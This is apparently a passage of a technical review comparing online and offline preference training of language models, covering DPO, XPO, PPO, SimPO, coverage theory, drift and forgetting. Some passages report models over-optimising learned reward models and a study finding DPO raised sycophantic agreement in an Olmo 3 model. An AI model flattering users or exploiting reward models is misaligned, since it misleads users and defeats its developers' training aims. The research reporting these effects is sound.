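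The two recommendations serve different aims. Kim and colleagues want the policy to match a target distribution, and moving the reference changes that target. When a program judges answers to math problems, developers mostly want correct answers, so a penalty that weakens does less harm.

### When the reference almost never gives a good response

Online DPO can label a response only after the policy has produced it, and the policy starts as a copy of the reference. Suppose the reference gives an excellent response once in a million attempts and otherwise gives mediocre ones, whose reward is lower by 1. At β = 0.05, the target policy gives the excellent response 99.8% of the time. But a first batch of 10,000 pairs has only a 2% chance of containing it. If it doesn't, the labels provide no reason to prefer any response to another, and the next batch is no more likely to contain the excellent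 one.

Xie and colleagues prove a general version of this. Even with only two possible responses, there is a reference for which online DPO can remain at least 0.125 below the best value of the objective for ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds of one pair each. The probability of this doesn't shrink as β does. The formula gives 6 rounds at β = 0.05 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01. The same result holds for offline DPO.

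The difficulty arises only when the penalty is weak. At β = 0.1, the target in the example would give the excellent response only 2% of the time, so a policy that never found it would lose little. The examples also leave out generalisation between responses, which probably helped the policies in Tajwar and colleagues' length experiments reach rare responses step by step.

These results complement the coverage improvement principle. Kim and colleagues describe what happens once the first batch is informative enough, and Xie and colleagues describe how long it can take to reach that point.

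### What deliberate exploration adds

Exploration means choosing responses for the information their labels will provide, even if the current policy would rarely give them. Xie and colleagues add one term to online DPO. Their method, exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), minimises

L_DPO(π) + α · Σ log π(ỹ|x)

where the responses ỹ come from the reference and α is positive. The new term makes the reference's usual responses less likely, which leaves more probability for others. It is the likelihood term from offline training with its sign reversed, as in the online version of Cen and colleagues' VPO.

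The term makes XPO optimistic. Among the reward functions that fit the labels about equally well, XPO favours those under which the best policy would score highest. If that optimism is justified, the policy gets a high reward, and otherwise new labels correct the overestimate.

XPO also pairs each response from the current policy with one from a fixed source, such as the reference model. According to Xie and colleagues, drawing both responses from the current policy can stop a method from exploring, even when the reference model covers good responses well.

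The number of labels XPO needs provably depends on how well the best possible data distribution could cover all the policies under consideration, not on how well the reference covers the target. With two possible responses, the constant that measures this coverage is at most 2, whatever the value of β. The proof assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss in every round. XPO's added term makes that minimum harder to find, because the loss is no longer convex even for linear softmax policies.

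Xie and colleagues ran three rounds of iterative DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with and without the new term. XPO's final length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate was 29.4%, compared with 27.3% for ordinary iterative DPO, and its Arena-Hard score was 27.2, compared with 24.9. On grade-school mathematics, XPO scored 76.0% and iterative DPO 72.9%. But Xie and colleagues warn that win rates on the two chat benchmarks can differ by 3 or 4 points between random seeds, so chance could explain the gains on those benchmarks.

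Xiong and colleagues use two policies. The main one is the best policy for the current reward estimate. The other, the "enhancer", is chosen to make comparisons between its responses and the main policy's as informative as possible, within a limit on its KL from the main policy. With d features, the method needs on the order of d²/ε² labels to come within ε of the best objective value, and it does not need an initial dataset with good coverage. The number of labels also grows with the range of possible rewards.

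The required uncertainty can't be computed exactly for a neural network, so Xiong and colleagues use a substitute. The policy generates several responses, and the one a reward model scores highest becomes the enhancer's response. This best-of-n sampling makes any response at most n times likelier. With the eight responses they used, a one-in-a-million response would still have at most a 1 in 125,000 chance of being picked. The technique improves the quality of the pairs, but it can't solve the problem of very rare good responses.

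### Exploration saves labels, not computing time

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count labels and sampled responses separately. With exploration, the number of labels needed can be independent of the reference model's coverage, but they prove that the number of sampled responses needed can't be.

As before, C* is the largest density ratio between the target policy and the reference. In the worst case, with enough features and rewards in a range of 1, any method must generate on the order of C* or exp(1/(2β)) responses, whichever is smaller, unless it labels a fixed share of all possible responses, which is infeasible for text. At β = 0.05, exp(1/(2β)) is about 22,000. The worst-case example contains one hidden good response, which a method can find either by drawing from the reference until it appears or by trying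 an enormous number of policies.

The paper's own method, SpannerSampling, still draws many pairs from the reference, but it needs fewer labels because it labels a pair only when its features differ enough from those already labelled. If 10,000 pairs all differ in roughly the same way and one more differs in a new way, a few labels are enough for the 10,000, and the unusual pair gets a label too. The number of labels then depends on the number of features, β and the desired accuracy, but not on how rarely the reference produces good responses.

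After this first phase, the method fits a reward to the labels and collects more labels. To sample from the policy for that reward, it draws responses from the reference and accepts each with a probability that rises with the response's estimated reward. It does not use the estimate where the labels leave too much uncertainty. Even the finished policy needs up to about C* reference samples for each response, so the method takes a lot of computation to use as well as to train.

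XPO explores only by changing the training loss. Foster and colleagues also prove that, for linear softmax policies, no method of this kind can in general both need few labels and run in a manageable time.

Exploring token by token could reduce the number of samples needed. If each of ten tokens is four times as likely under the target, the whole response is about a million times as likely, but the ratio for any single token is only 4. Foster and colleagues prove that a method can use this if the target's next-token choices also have the linear form. A good reference model therefore remains necessary for practical training, whether or not the method explores.

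### How fresh must the samples be?

A strictly online method updates the response-generating model after every training step. Lanchantin and colleagues tested how much this matters by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and copying the trained weights to the generating model after every step, after every 5, 10 or 100 steps, or never. They call the intermediate settings semi-online. A program checked the answers to mathematics problems, and a reward model scored responses to ordinary chat requests.

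| Generating model updated | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Never (offline DPO) | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9% | unstable | unstable |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| Every 5 steps | not tested | 78.7% | 49.8 |
| Every step (online DPO) | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
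| Every step (GRPO) | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

In mathematics, responses up to 100 steps old worked as well as fresh ones, within a standard error of about 1.5 points. On chat, updating every 10 steps nearly matched online DPO on AlpacaEval but scored 7 points lower on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge. With an older GPT-4 model as the judge, the Arena-Hard gap almost disappeared. All online and semi-online runs clearly beat offline DPO.

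The number of steps is only a rough measure of freshness, because coverage depends on how far the policy moves between updates of the generating model. The chat experiment used 1,000 prompts, and a full pass over them took 32 steps, so 100 steps meant about three passes on old responses. The experiments also used a single starting model, and the best interval between updates may differ for others.

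During mathematics training, the next-token distribution became much more concentrated in every run that updated the generating model, so its token choices varied less. Lanchantin and colleagues couldn't tell whether offline DPO had the same effect, because they measured concentration only on the generated responses, which in offline DPO came from the starting model. Adding a term that rewards varied token choices didn't reliably prevent the concentration.

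*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found a similar tolerance with a method designed for old samples. It trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and updated the model that generated the samples at intervals of 8 to 128 steps. Accuracy stayed between 46.3% and 46.6%, although the method doesn't use importance weights to correct for the age of the samples.

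Old samples do more harm when the loss contains a reverse KL. *AsyncOPD* (2026) studied distillation in which the student's responses are some steps out of date. The forward KL was fairly robust to this, but the reverse KL was vulnerable because it weights each term by the student's own probabilities. Online DPO doesn't estimate the reverse KL from its samples, which may be why it can use responses from a slightly older policy, as long as they still cover what the current policy is likely to write.

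## Do online methods win when the comparison is controlled?

Online methods win most comparisons with offline ones, but the two methods often differ in more than the source of their training responses. In Kim and colleagues' summarisation experiment, for instance, the online method also had more labels. The most careful test so far kept the loss and the original labels the same and changed the source of the training responses.

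### The same loss on old and new responses

At Google DeepMind, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared online and offline training with the IPO loss. They used four datasets: OpenAI's Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and user votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots. Each experiment went as follows:

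1. The researchers trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on the original labels. This model stood in for human judges and relabelled every pair.
2. For offline training, a policy with 770 million parameters learned directly from the relabelled pairs.
3. For online training, a smaller preference model, the proxy, first learned from the same relabelled pairs. The policy then wrote two responses to each prompt, the proxy picked the better one, and the policy trained on the result.

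Online training therefore used new responses but no new golden labels. If anything, the tuning favoured offline training, for which the researchers tried three learning rates, three values of β and two training lengths. For online training, they used one fixed configuration, which earlier work had tuned on the summarisation task.

They plotted each checkpoint's win rate, as judged by the golden model, against its reverse KL from the SFT model. For both methods, the win rate rose at first and then fell as the KL increased. At the same KL, online training generally had the higher win rate. Its best win rate was also higher on all four datasets, with the largest differences on summarisation and helpfulness.

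This result limits what the KL argument can explain. If offline training did worse only because it moved the policy too far from the reference, offline and online policies with the same reverse KL should perform equally well. But reverse KL is an average, so two policies can both be 20 nats from the reference while one favours good responses and the other favours strange ones. The gap may still come from the offline loss letting probability go to the wrong responses.

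Runs with equal KL can also differ in compute, since online training has to generate text and run the proxy. The T5 models in these experiments are years old and much weaker than current ones, and the evaluation used prompts from the training set, so the size of the gap may be different today.

### Which explanations survived?

Tang and colleagues tested several possible reasons for the gap, including that online training covers a wider range of responses. To check this, they saved every pair from an online run and used them as offline data. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from small numerical differences. When the pairs are shuffled, the policy gets the same responses and labels, but few of the responses resemble what it would write at that point in training.

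Training on the shuffled pairs did little better than ordinary offline training on three of the datasets, but it came close to the online result on Chatbot Arena. Light shuffling did not hurt performance, which agrees with Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that slightly old samples can work as well as fresh ones.

The dataset's overall coverage therefore can't explain most of the gap. Theories that assume exact optimisation don't predict this result, because the order of the pairs wouldn't matter if training always found the exact minimum of the loss. The explanation probably involves the path training takes or the model's limited capacity.

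Another possible explanation was that the offline responses were too poor. To test this, the researchers generated both responses in every pair with the final online policy and labelled them with the golden model. Offline training on these much better responses raised the win rate only slightly above that of the SFT model. In theory, the optimum should be better than the policy that generated the data, but only if that policy gives every response some probability. In practice, the online policy had probably stopped generating many of the responses that the SFT model was still likely to generate, so the pairs contained little information about them.

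Another test varied which model generated each response in the pair. Offline training worked better when at least one response came from the SFT model than when both came from later policies. Making the two responses more different didn't help by itself. For offline data in these experiments, closeness to the starting policy mattered more than the quality of the responses or the contrast between them.

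The researchers also tested whether better classification leads to better writing. A policy can act as a classifier by choosing the response with the higher implicit reward. On the original pairs, offline policies were 60–70% accurate, while online policies stayed just below 50%. The online policies still wrote better responses, and among the offline runs, accuracy had little relation to win rate. The proxy classified better than any of the policies, so it may still have helped online training by supplying better labels.

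When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with supervised fine-tuning on the better response of each pair, online training still did better on most tasks, so the contrastive loss was not the only cause of its advantage. On Chatbot Arena, offline training was about as good and sometimes slightly better. With supervised fine-tuning, unlike with IPO, shuffled online data worked about as well as true online training, so having the right collection of responses was enough.

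The researchers tested policies of up to 11 billion parameters on three of the tasks, and the gap narrowed only slowly with size. On two of those tasks, shuffled online data came much closer to the online result as the policy grew, so coverage may explain more of the gap in larger models.

A test with more recent models also found that the source of the pairs matters. *CroCo* (2026) trained EuroLLM-9B on pairs it had written itself and on pairs from aya-3B. DPO came out ahead in 10 of 14 settings with EuroLLM-9B's own pairs, but with aya-3B's pairs it gained at most 1.7 points and often nothing. The paper attributes this to which model wrote the pairs, not to their quality. But aya-3B is smaller, so weaker responses could explain part of the difference.

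### PPO against DPO

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods in theory and in practice. It proves that every policy PPO can find from a preference dataset also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot find every policy that minimises the DPO loss.

The first half follows from DPO's derivation, because the policy that is exactly optimal for the best-fitting reward model has an implicit reward that fits the labels as well as that model does.

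For the second half, they use a counterexample much like Song and colleagues', in which the reference policy never gives one of three responses, y₃. The dataset contains only the judgement that y₁ beats y₂, so the DPO loss is zero for any policy that sometimes gives y₁ and never gives y₂. One such policy gives y₁ 10% of the time and y₃ 90% of the time. PPO can't return this policy, because giving y₃ makes the KL penalty infinite.

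The strict difference holds only if the reference gives y₃ a probability of exactly zero. If the policy and the reference both give every response some probability, the policy is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward. A reward model with those scores would fit the labels just as well, and PPO could return the same policy. The theorem therefore doesn't separate the methods for real language models. Any difference in practice depends on which of the many possible solutions training tends to find.

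Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks on eight prompts and eight responses. Both DPO and the reward model overrated some responses that were not in the data. DPO raised the probability of one group of these responses from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO's KL penalty limited the effect of the reward model's errors.

The larger experiments used two models from 2023: Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters for dialogue, and Code Llama with 34 billion for programming. For iterative DPO, a reward model or a set of program tests labelled the new responses.

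| Task | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless dialogue, reward score | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| SafeRLHF, safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| SafeRLHF, relative helpfulness | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | 1.69 |
| APPS, introductory programming problems | 38.6% | not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests, competition problems | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

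On the dialogue task, GPT-4 preferred PPO's response in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%. After one pass over the CodeContests data, the DPO model often wrote meaningless code.

These results show that a well-tuned PPO can beat DPO by a wide margin, but the two methods differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of sampling. Without tuning, PPO solved 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, far fewer than the SFT model. Rescaling the advantages (how much better each response did than expected) raised this to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and a slowly moving reference to 44.4%. Since the best version let the reference follow the policy, its success isn't evidence for staying close to a fixed reference.

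In the programming tasks, PPO also learned from different information than DPO did. Tests scored every program PPO wrote, while DPO on CodeContests learned from correct and incorrect programs that came with the dataset. Iterative DPO on APPS learned from its own programs with nearly perfect labels but still failed to beat the SFT model, so fresh samples alone were not enough. This failure doesn't seem to be an unavoidable weakness of the DPO loss, since online DPO did as well as GRPO in Lanchantin and colleagues' later tests on mathematics.

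In one of the safety experiments, DPO reached a safety rate of only 55.4% when it started from a model fine-tuned on an unrelated dataset. Fine-tuning that model on the safe responses before DPO raised the rate to 71.8%. As in Tang and colleagues' experiments, offline training worked better when the starting model was closer to the preference data.

### Drift and forgetting

Training on one task can damage a model's performance on others. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much of this forgetting occurs under reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up objects. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward for success and no KL penalty.

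One study trained dozens of models with different settings and compared those that did equally well on the new task. Reinforcement learning left performance on unrelated tasks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it substantially, most sharply in mathematics.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the best predictor of forgetting was the forward KL, KL(π₀‖π), where π₀ is the model before training. They measured it on prompts from the new task, so predicting forgetting required no data from the old tasks. In a small image-classification experiment, a curve fitted to the forward KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting and one fitted to the reverse KL explained 93%, so the experiment is weak evidence that the direction matters. For language models, the forward KL explained 71%.

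One experiment compared four methods on the science task to find out why reinforcement learning drifted less. Two trained on the model's own responses and two on fixed responses, and one method in each pair used a negative gradient. Both methods that trained on the model's own responses reached the same accuracy as the offline methods with less drift. SimPO, the offline contrastive method, behaved like supervised fine-tuning despite its negative gradient. This is evidence that sampling from the policy, rather than the negative gradient, explains the smaller drift.

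A theorem in the paper may explain how this happens. Under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the always-right policy with the smallest reverse KL from the starting model, even without an explicit penalty. For example, suppose the starting model gives a wrong answer 50% of the time and two right answers 30% and 20% of the time. Keeping only the right answers raises their probabilities to 60% and 40%, which gives the smallest reverse KL an always-right policy can have, log 2 or 0.69 nats. Supervised fine-tuning on a dataset that contains only the rarer right answer would give a reverse KL of log 5, or 1.61 nats.

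The theorem can't fully explain the measurements, because it concerns the reverse KL and the forward KL predicted forgetting best. In the example, the forward KL is infinite for both policies, since neither ever gives the wrong answer that the starting model gave half the time.

Supervised fine-tuning can also limit drift without sampling from the model being trained. In the image experiment, the researchers could calculate which correct labels would keep the model closest to its starting point. Supervised fine-tuning on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In another test, supervised fine-tuning on data from a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's balance between learning and forgetting. A fixed dataset can therefore work as well as online training, but developers may need online training to create it.

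These findings apply to tasks with checkable answers and models of moderate size, and they don't come from comparing online and offline training on the same preference labels. They show that online training can keep a model close to its starting point without estimating a KL penalty, so the need for samples to measure that penalty can't fully explain online training's advantage.

### When a model's own responses are worse data

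In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found that whether training on a model's own responses works better depends on the model. They trained three models with DPO on the same prompts, using either static responses from UltraFeedback or responses from the model itself. The same preference model, PairRM, labelled both sets. They then trained each resulting model for a second round.

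The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. The last column shows how often PairRM ranked the model's own responses above the static ones before that round of training.

| Model before training | Win rate | After static pairs | After its own pairs | Own responses preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% | 62% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% | 40% |
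| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 23% |
| Llama after static pairs | 27.7% | 27.8% | 40.6% | 66% |
| Zephyr after static pairs | 20.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 66% |
| Phi-2 after static pairs | 6.0% | 6.4% | 4.9% | 25% |

In the first round, Llama gained three times as much from its own pairs as from static ones, while Zephyr gained only 0.4 times as much. After a round of training on static pairs, Zephyr also did better with its own pairs.

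Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages of alignment. In the "preference injection" stage, a model rarely produces good responses, so it benefits from diverse data that show it what people prefer. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it can already produce good responses and benefits more from high-quality data, which it can often write itself. They tell the stages apart by how often the model's responses beat the static ones, shown in the last column of the table. If the model's responses usually win, it has reached the second stage and it is time to switch to training on them.

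To separate quality from authorship, they also trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better than the static ones but less diverse. In the first round, Zephyr gained 5.4 points from Llama's responses, far less than the 12.7 from static pairs. After a round of static pairs, it gained 8.6 points from Llama's responses, 3.0 from more static pairs and 12.5 from its own responses. Quality therefore seems to explain part of the change between stages, but Zephyr still gained more from its own responses. The comparison doesn't isolate diversity, because the datasets also differed in quality and authorship.

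The test for the stages isn't perfect. After Zephyr trained on its own pairs, its responses beat the static ones 58% of the time, but static pairs were still better for the next round. The researchers attribute this to Zephyr's responses being of lower quality when the comparison adjusts for length. Results were mostly similar with another loss, SLiC, but Llama fell from 28.9% to 12.7% when it trained on static pairs and then on its own.

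Most of the models with weak results are also old or small. Zephyr and Phi-2 date from 2023, and the other models that benefited more from static pairs were Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The differences for Phi-2 are too small to mean much on this benchmark, but the large reversal for Zephyr fits the theory that a model's own samples help only after it can produce some good responses.

### Offline recipes in current use

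Offline training remains attractive when generating responses is expensive. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to research questions on the web. They estimated that 50 steps of GRPO would cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They instead used supervised fine-tuning on 33,000 successful research sessions, followed by DPO on about 21,000 pairs.

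DPO improved the fine-tuned model on all six benchmarks. On BrowseComp-ZH, a test of difficult web searches in Chinese, it raised the score from 24.2 to 26.6, slightly above the 25.5 scored by WebSailor-32B, a much larger agent trained with online reinforcement learning. The DPO-trained model, OffSeeker, scored higher than WebExplorer-8B, an online-trained agent of similar size, on three benchmarks and lower on three.

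The result shows that offline training can produce a competitive research agent. It doesn't rule out a benefit from online training, because the agents differ in their data and starting models. For a larger agent, WebSailor-v2, online reinforcement learning raised the BrowseComp-ZH score from 28.3 to 44.1.

OffSeeker's pairs also came from its own fine-tuned model. For each task, the model attempted several searches, a language model scored them, and the researchers paired the two best with the two worst. The training was offline but close to on-policy, in Zhao and colleagues' terms, because the policy had generated the fixed dataset just before DPO began. The experiment therefore supports training on a single batch of the model's own samples, but provides little evidence about training on another model's responses.

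Other recipes do use another model's responses successfully. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue that the difference in quality between two responses can matter more than the quality of either. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, to prefer responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. They always counted the larger model's response as better, so they didn't need a judge. On 11 benchmarks, the resulting model matched the original Tülu 3 recipe, which used much stronger models to write responses and GPT-4o to judge them.

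A simpler experiment shows how this can work. Before training, a Llama 3.2 model wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. But DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and the model began turning almost every word into a heading. DPO trained the model toward more headings, far beyond the three in the preferred responses. This can improve a model when the direction is useful, but the pairs do little to limit how the model extrapolates.

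Tang and colleagues found that greater contrast didn't help by itself, which seems to contradict this. Geng and colleagues give a condition that may reconcile the results, which is that the preferred response shouldn't be much worse than what the model being trained can already write. Their pairs met this condition, while Tang and colleagues' high-contrast pairs came from policies that had moved far from the starting model.

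The Allen Institute for AI used the idea in *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented family of models. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones. The model averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks before training on this data. Further supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

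In a separate comparison, the average score was 70.1 after supervised fine-tuning, 72.7 with DPO added and 71.9 with reinforcement learning added instead. DPO followed by reinforcement learning gave 74.1. Each result comes from a single run, so the gap between DPO and reinforcement learning is uncertain. The two stages seem to complement each other, since DPO slightly reduced the score for following precise instructions while reinforcement learning raised it by several points.

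The developers removed the KL penalty from the reinforcement-learning stage and report that this caused neither instability nor over-optimisation. They used about 14 times as much computing power to generate responses as to train the 7-billion-parameter model, which helps explain why they still found an offline stage worthwhile.

However, fixed pairs from only two models can fail to improve the model trained on them. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on pairs from a large pool of models, with a language model as the judge. Its average score on four benchmarks rose by 4.80 points. When one larger and one smaller model wrote all the pairs for the same prompts, the average fell by 0.14 points.

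They trace the difference to style. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%. If each pair contains one response from each model, the accuracy of guessing the preferred response from bullet points alone is

½ + ½ · |0.80 − 0.30| = 75%

More data of the same kind won't remove this shortcut, so the policy can still learn to imitate the larger model's style without improving its answers. Using more models reduced the problem for most of the models tested, even without a judge. Sun and colleagues also found that diversity helps weaker models, though here a varied pool also makes misleading patterns less consistent.

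The pairs can also change behaviour that nobody meant to train. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often after DPO. That stage used 125,000 pairs from the two Qwen3 models, 125,000 pairs with GPT-based labels and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. Training only on the GPT-labelled pairs led to less sycophancy than training only on the Qwen3 pairs. The later reinforcement-learning stage was online but did not remove the problem.

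## Why would sampling help if it adds no new human judgements?

In many online runs, a reward model trained on the old labels scores everything the policy writes. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point out that these scores can't contain new information about what people prefer. Their argument uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Because the reward model and its scores depend on people's preferences only through the labelled pairs, they hold no more information about those preferences than the pairs do.

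Sampling isn't strictly necessary, because one could in principle compute the optimal policy for a given reward model by summing over every possible continuation of every prefix.

The inequality doesn't account for knowledge the reward model has from other sources, such as a larger network's better grasp of language, or for how hard the information is to use. For example, the number 8,633 already determines its two prime factors, but telling someone that they are 89 and 97 saves the work of finding them.

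### When both procedures give the same policy

Swamy and colleagues first prove that, under idealised assumptions, online and offline training have the same solution. In the simplest version, the objective has no reference policy and instead includes an entropy bonus, H(π), which rewards variety. H(π) is the average of −log π over the policy's responses.

The offline method treats log π(y|x) as the reward of a response and looks for the policy that makes the labellers' choices most probable. Call that policy π̂. The online method fits a separate reward model r̂ with the same loss, then maximises E_π[r̂] + H(π). If reward models and policies can express the same reward functions, both fits minimise the same loss over the same functions, so r̂ must equal log π̂. The online objective becomes

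E_π[log π̂(y|x) − log π(y|x)] = −KL(π‖π̂)

Its maximum is zero, at π = π̂. After all its sampling, reinforcement learning returns the offline policy.

The result holds for any amount of data and any coverage. It doesn't contradict the coverage separation, which limits the reward model's scores but not DPO's implicit rewards, so the two can express different sets of functions. The theorem also assumes exact optimisation. If several policies fit the labels equally well, both procedures have the same set of solutions but may still reach different ones in training.

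With a reference policy, the proof assumes that the network can represent the best-fitting of all possible policies. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* shows that RLHF and offline DPO can match each other without this assumption if the reward model can express exactly the implicit rewards that the policy can produce. Online DPO can then outperform both, but in that analysis its new responses receive true preference labels, which add information.

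Swamy and colleagues also point out that the samples in SPIN are redundant at every step if the loss is linear. SPIN trains a model to prefer human demonstrations to its own responses. With a linear loss, the term for the model's own responses contains E_π[∇log π], which is zero, so the average update is the same as in supervised fine-tuning.

### The same loss with self-written pairs

To see where the theory fails, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters on the TL;DR summarization dataset. For offline DPO, they used the dataset's human-labelled pairs. For online DPO, they first trained a reward model on the same pairs, starting from the same SFT model. The policy then generated 25 summaries per prompt, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst.

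Online DPO clearly beat offline DPO, although both took the same number of gradient steps. Its lead in win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points as the number of human labels varied. Training the finished offline model further with online DPO also improved it, and the result beat a second pass of offline DPO.

The summaries were "online" only in the narrow sense that the starting policy wrote them, all in one batch before training. This is one round of iterative DPO, so the gain didn't depend on updating the samples as the policy changed. The new pairs differed from the old ones in selection as well as authorship, because each contained the best and worst of 25 attempts.

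As a check on GPT-4o, the researchers added the reverse KL, estimated on the policies' own samples, to a measure of how well the policies fitted the labels. A round of online DPO improved this total too, but the improvement might come from a better fit, less drift (a lower reverse KL) or both.

### How much can the KL explain?

The KL explanation has a lot in its favour. DPO's loss doesn't control the reverse KL, policies can exploit this where the data have gaps, and HyPO improved on DPO by measuring the missing term. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, which shares three authors with the paper on coverage, calls poor regularisation "certainly a contributing factor", but gives four reasons to think it isn't the whole explanation.

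Controlling reverse KL may not explain all of the benefit of sampling. The most direct evidence is that HyPO, which adds a reverse-KL penalty to DPO, didn't close the gap to PPO, although better tuning of the penalty might have narrowed it further. Tang and colleagues also found that online training does better than offline training even at equal reverse KL.

Another reason, that both sides of the TL;DR comparison used the same regulariser, is weaker than it seems because the DPO loss constrains only the responses in its pairs. Replacing the pairs changes what the loss constrains, even if the formula and β stay the same. The online runs also computed probabilities at the sampling temperature of 0.1, which multiplies the network's next-token scores by ten, so the same β may not give an equally strong penalty. When online DPO started from the offline model, it used that model as its reference,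 while offline DPO always used the SFT model.

Swamy and colleagues also cite work on language-model agents in which online methods did better than offline ones, even though staying close to the reference policy wasn't particularly useful. Their last reason is that SimPO, an offline method, succeeds without a reference policy in its loss.

### SimPO and its limits as evidence

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replace DPO's implicit reward with the average log-probability per token:

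r(x, y) = (β/|y|) · log π(y|x)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response. The loss is −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − γ), where the margin γ is how much higher the preferred response y⁺ should score than y⁻. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on public chat data | 8.4% | 15.1% | 21.5% |
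| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.1% | 26.8% | 32.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on public chat data | 6.2% | 18.2% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26.0% | 40.3% | 44.7% |

The other parts of the loss matter a lot. Removing the division by length lowered the first model's win rate from 21.5% to 11.9% and made its responses long and repetitive. Setting the margin to zero lowered the win rate to 16.8%.

An explicit reference term is therefore unnecessary for good offline results. But Meng and colleagues report that SimPO's policies still had a fairly small KL from the reference, which they attribute to a small learning rate, varied data and the robustness of language models. They measured this KL on held-out preferred responses, so it isn't the reverse KL and could miss drift on other responses. In addition, for the two Instruct models, the starting model had written the training pairs itself. These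 experiments compare one offline method with another, so they provide little evidence about why online training does better than either.

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested online training without a reference model. They derived the core of SimPO from the same entropy-bonus objective that Swamy and colleagues use in their simplest theorem, though SimPO's length division and margin don't follow from it. They then optimised that objective online on TL;DR with RLOO, a variant of REINFORCE.

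At a learning rate that worked well with a KL penalty, every model trained with the entropy bonus soon over-optimised the reward model. A rate ten times lower stabilised the models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters, but the 1-billion-parameter model did about as well without the bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model never beat its SFT starting point, even at a rate twenty times lower.

Çağatan and Akgün attribute this to how the two terms respond to drift. A KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference and pulls it back, whereas an entropy bonus rewards a response more the less likely it is, even if it is nonsense. They ran each setting only once, so the odd result for the middle model could partly be chance, but the failures were large. The KL penalty may be essential for keeping online training stable against a learned reward model, even if it isn't what gives online training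 its advantage.

### Other explanations

Tang and colleagues suggested that samples from the policy are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't explain how the samples help when their labels come from a reward model trained on the old data. The samples may help by showing where the policy goes wrong. According to Zhao and colleagues, they can reveal ranking failures that fixed comparisons miss. Training on the reward model's labels can then correct these failures.

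Redundant samples might also make the optimisation easier, much as extra digits make a Sudoku easier even when the original ones already determine the solution. To test this, Swamy and colleagues also generated summaries for the prompts in the SFT dataset, which nearly tripled the online training set. The win rate barely changed. This is evidence against the idea that adding more samples keeps helping, though the first batch may already have provided most of the benefit.

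A third possibility is that reward models make better use of varied data than policies do. The original TL;DR pairs came from many models, so the researchers built a narrower dataset in which the SFT policy wrote both summaries in each pair and GPT-4o chose the winner. Applying online DPO to the offline model still improved it, which suggests that the gain doesn't require varied data.

In the same experiment, when online DPO started from the SFT model, it only matched offline DPO. The offline pairs now came from the SFT model too, so both methods trained on similar text. One would expect this result if much of the original gap was due to the source of the summaries.

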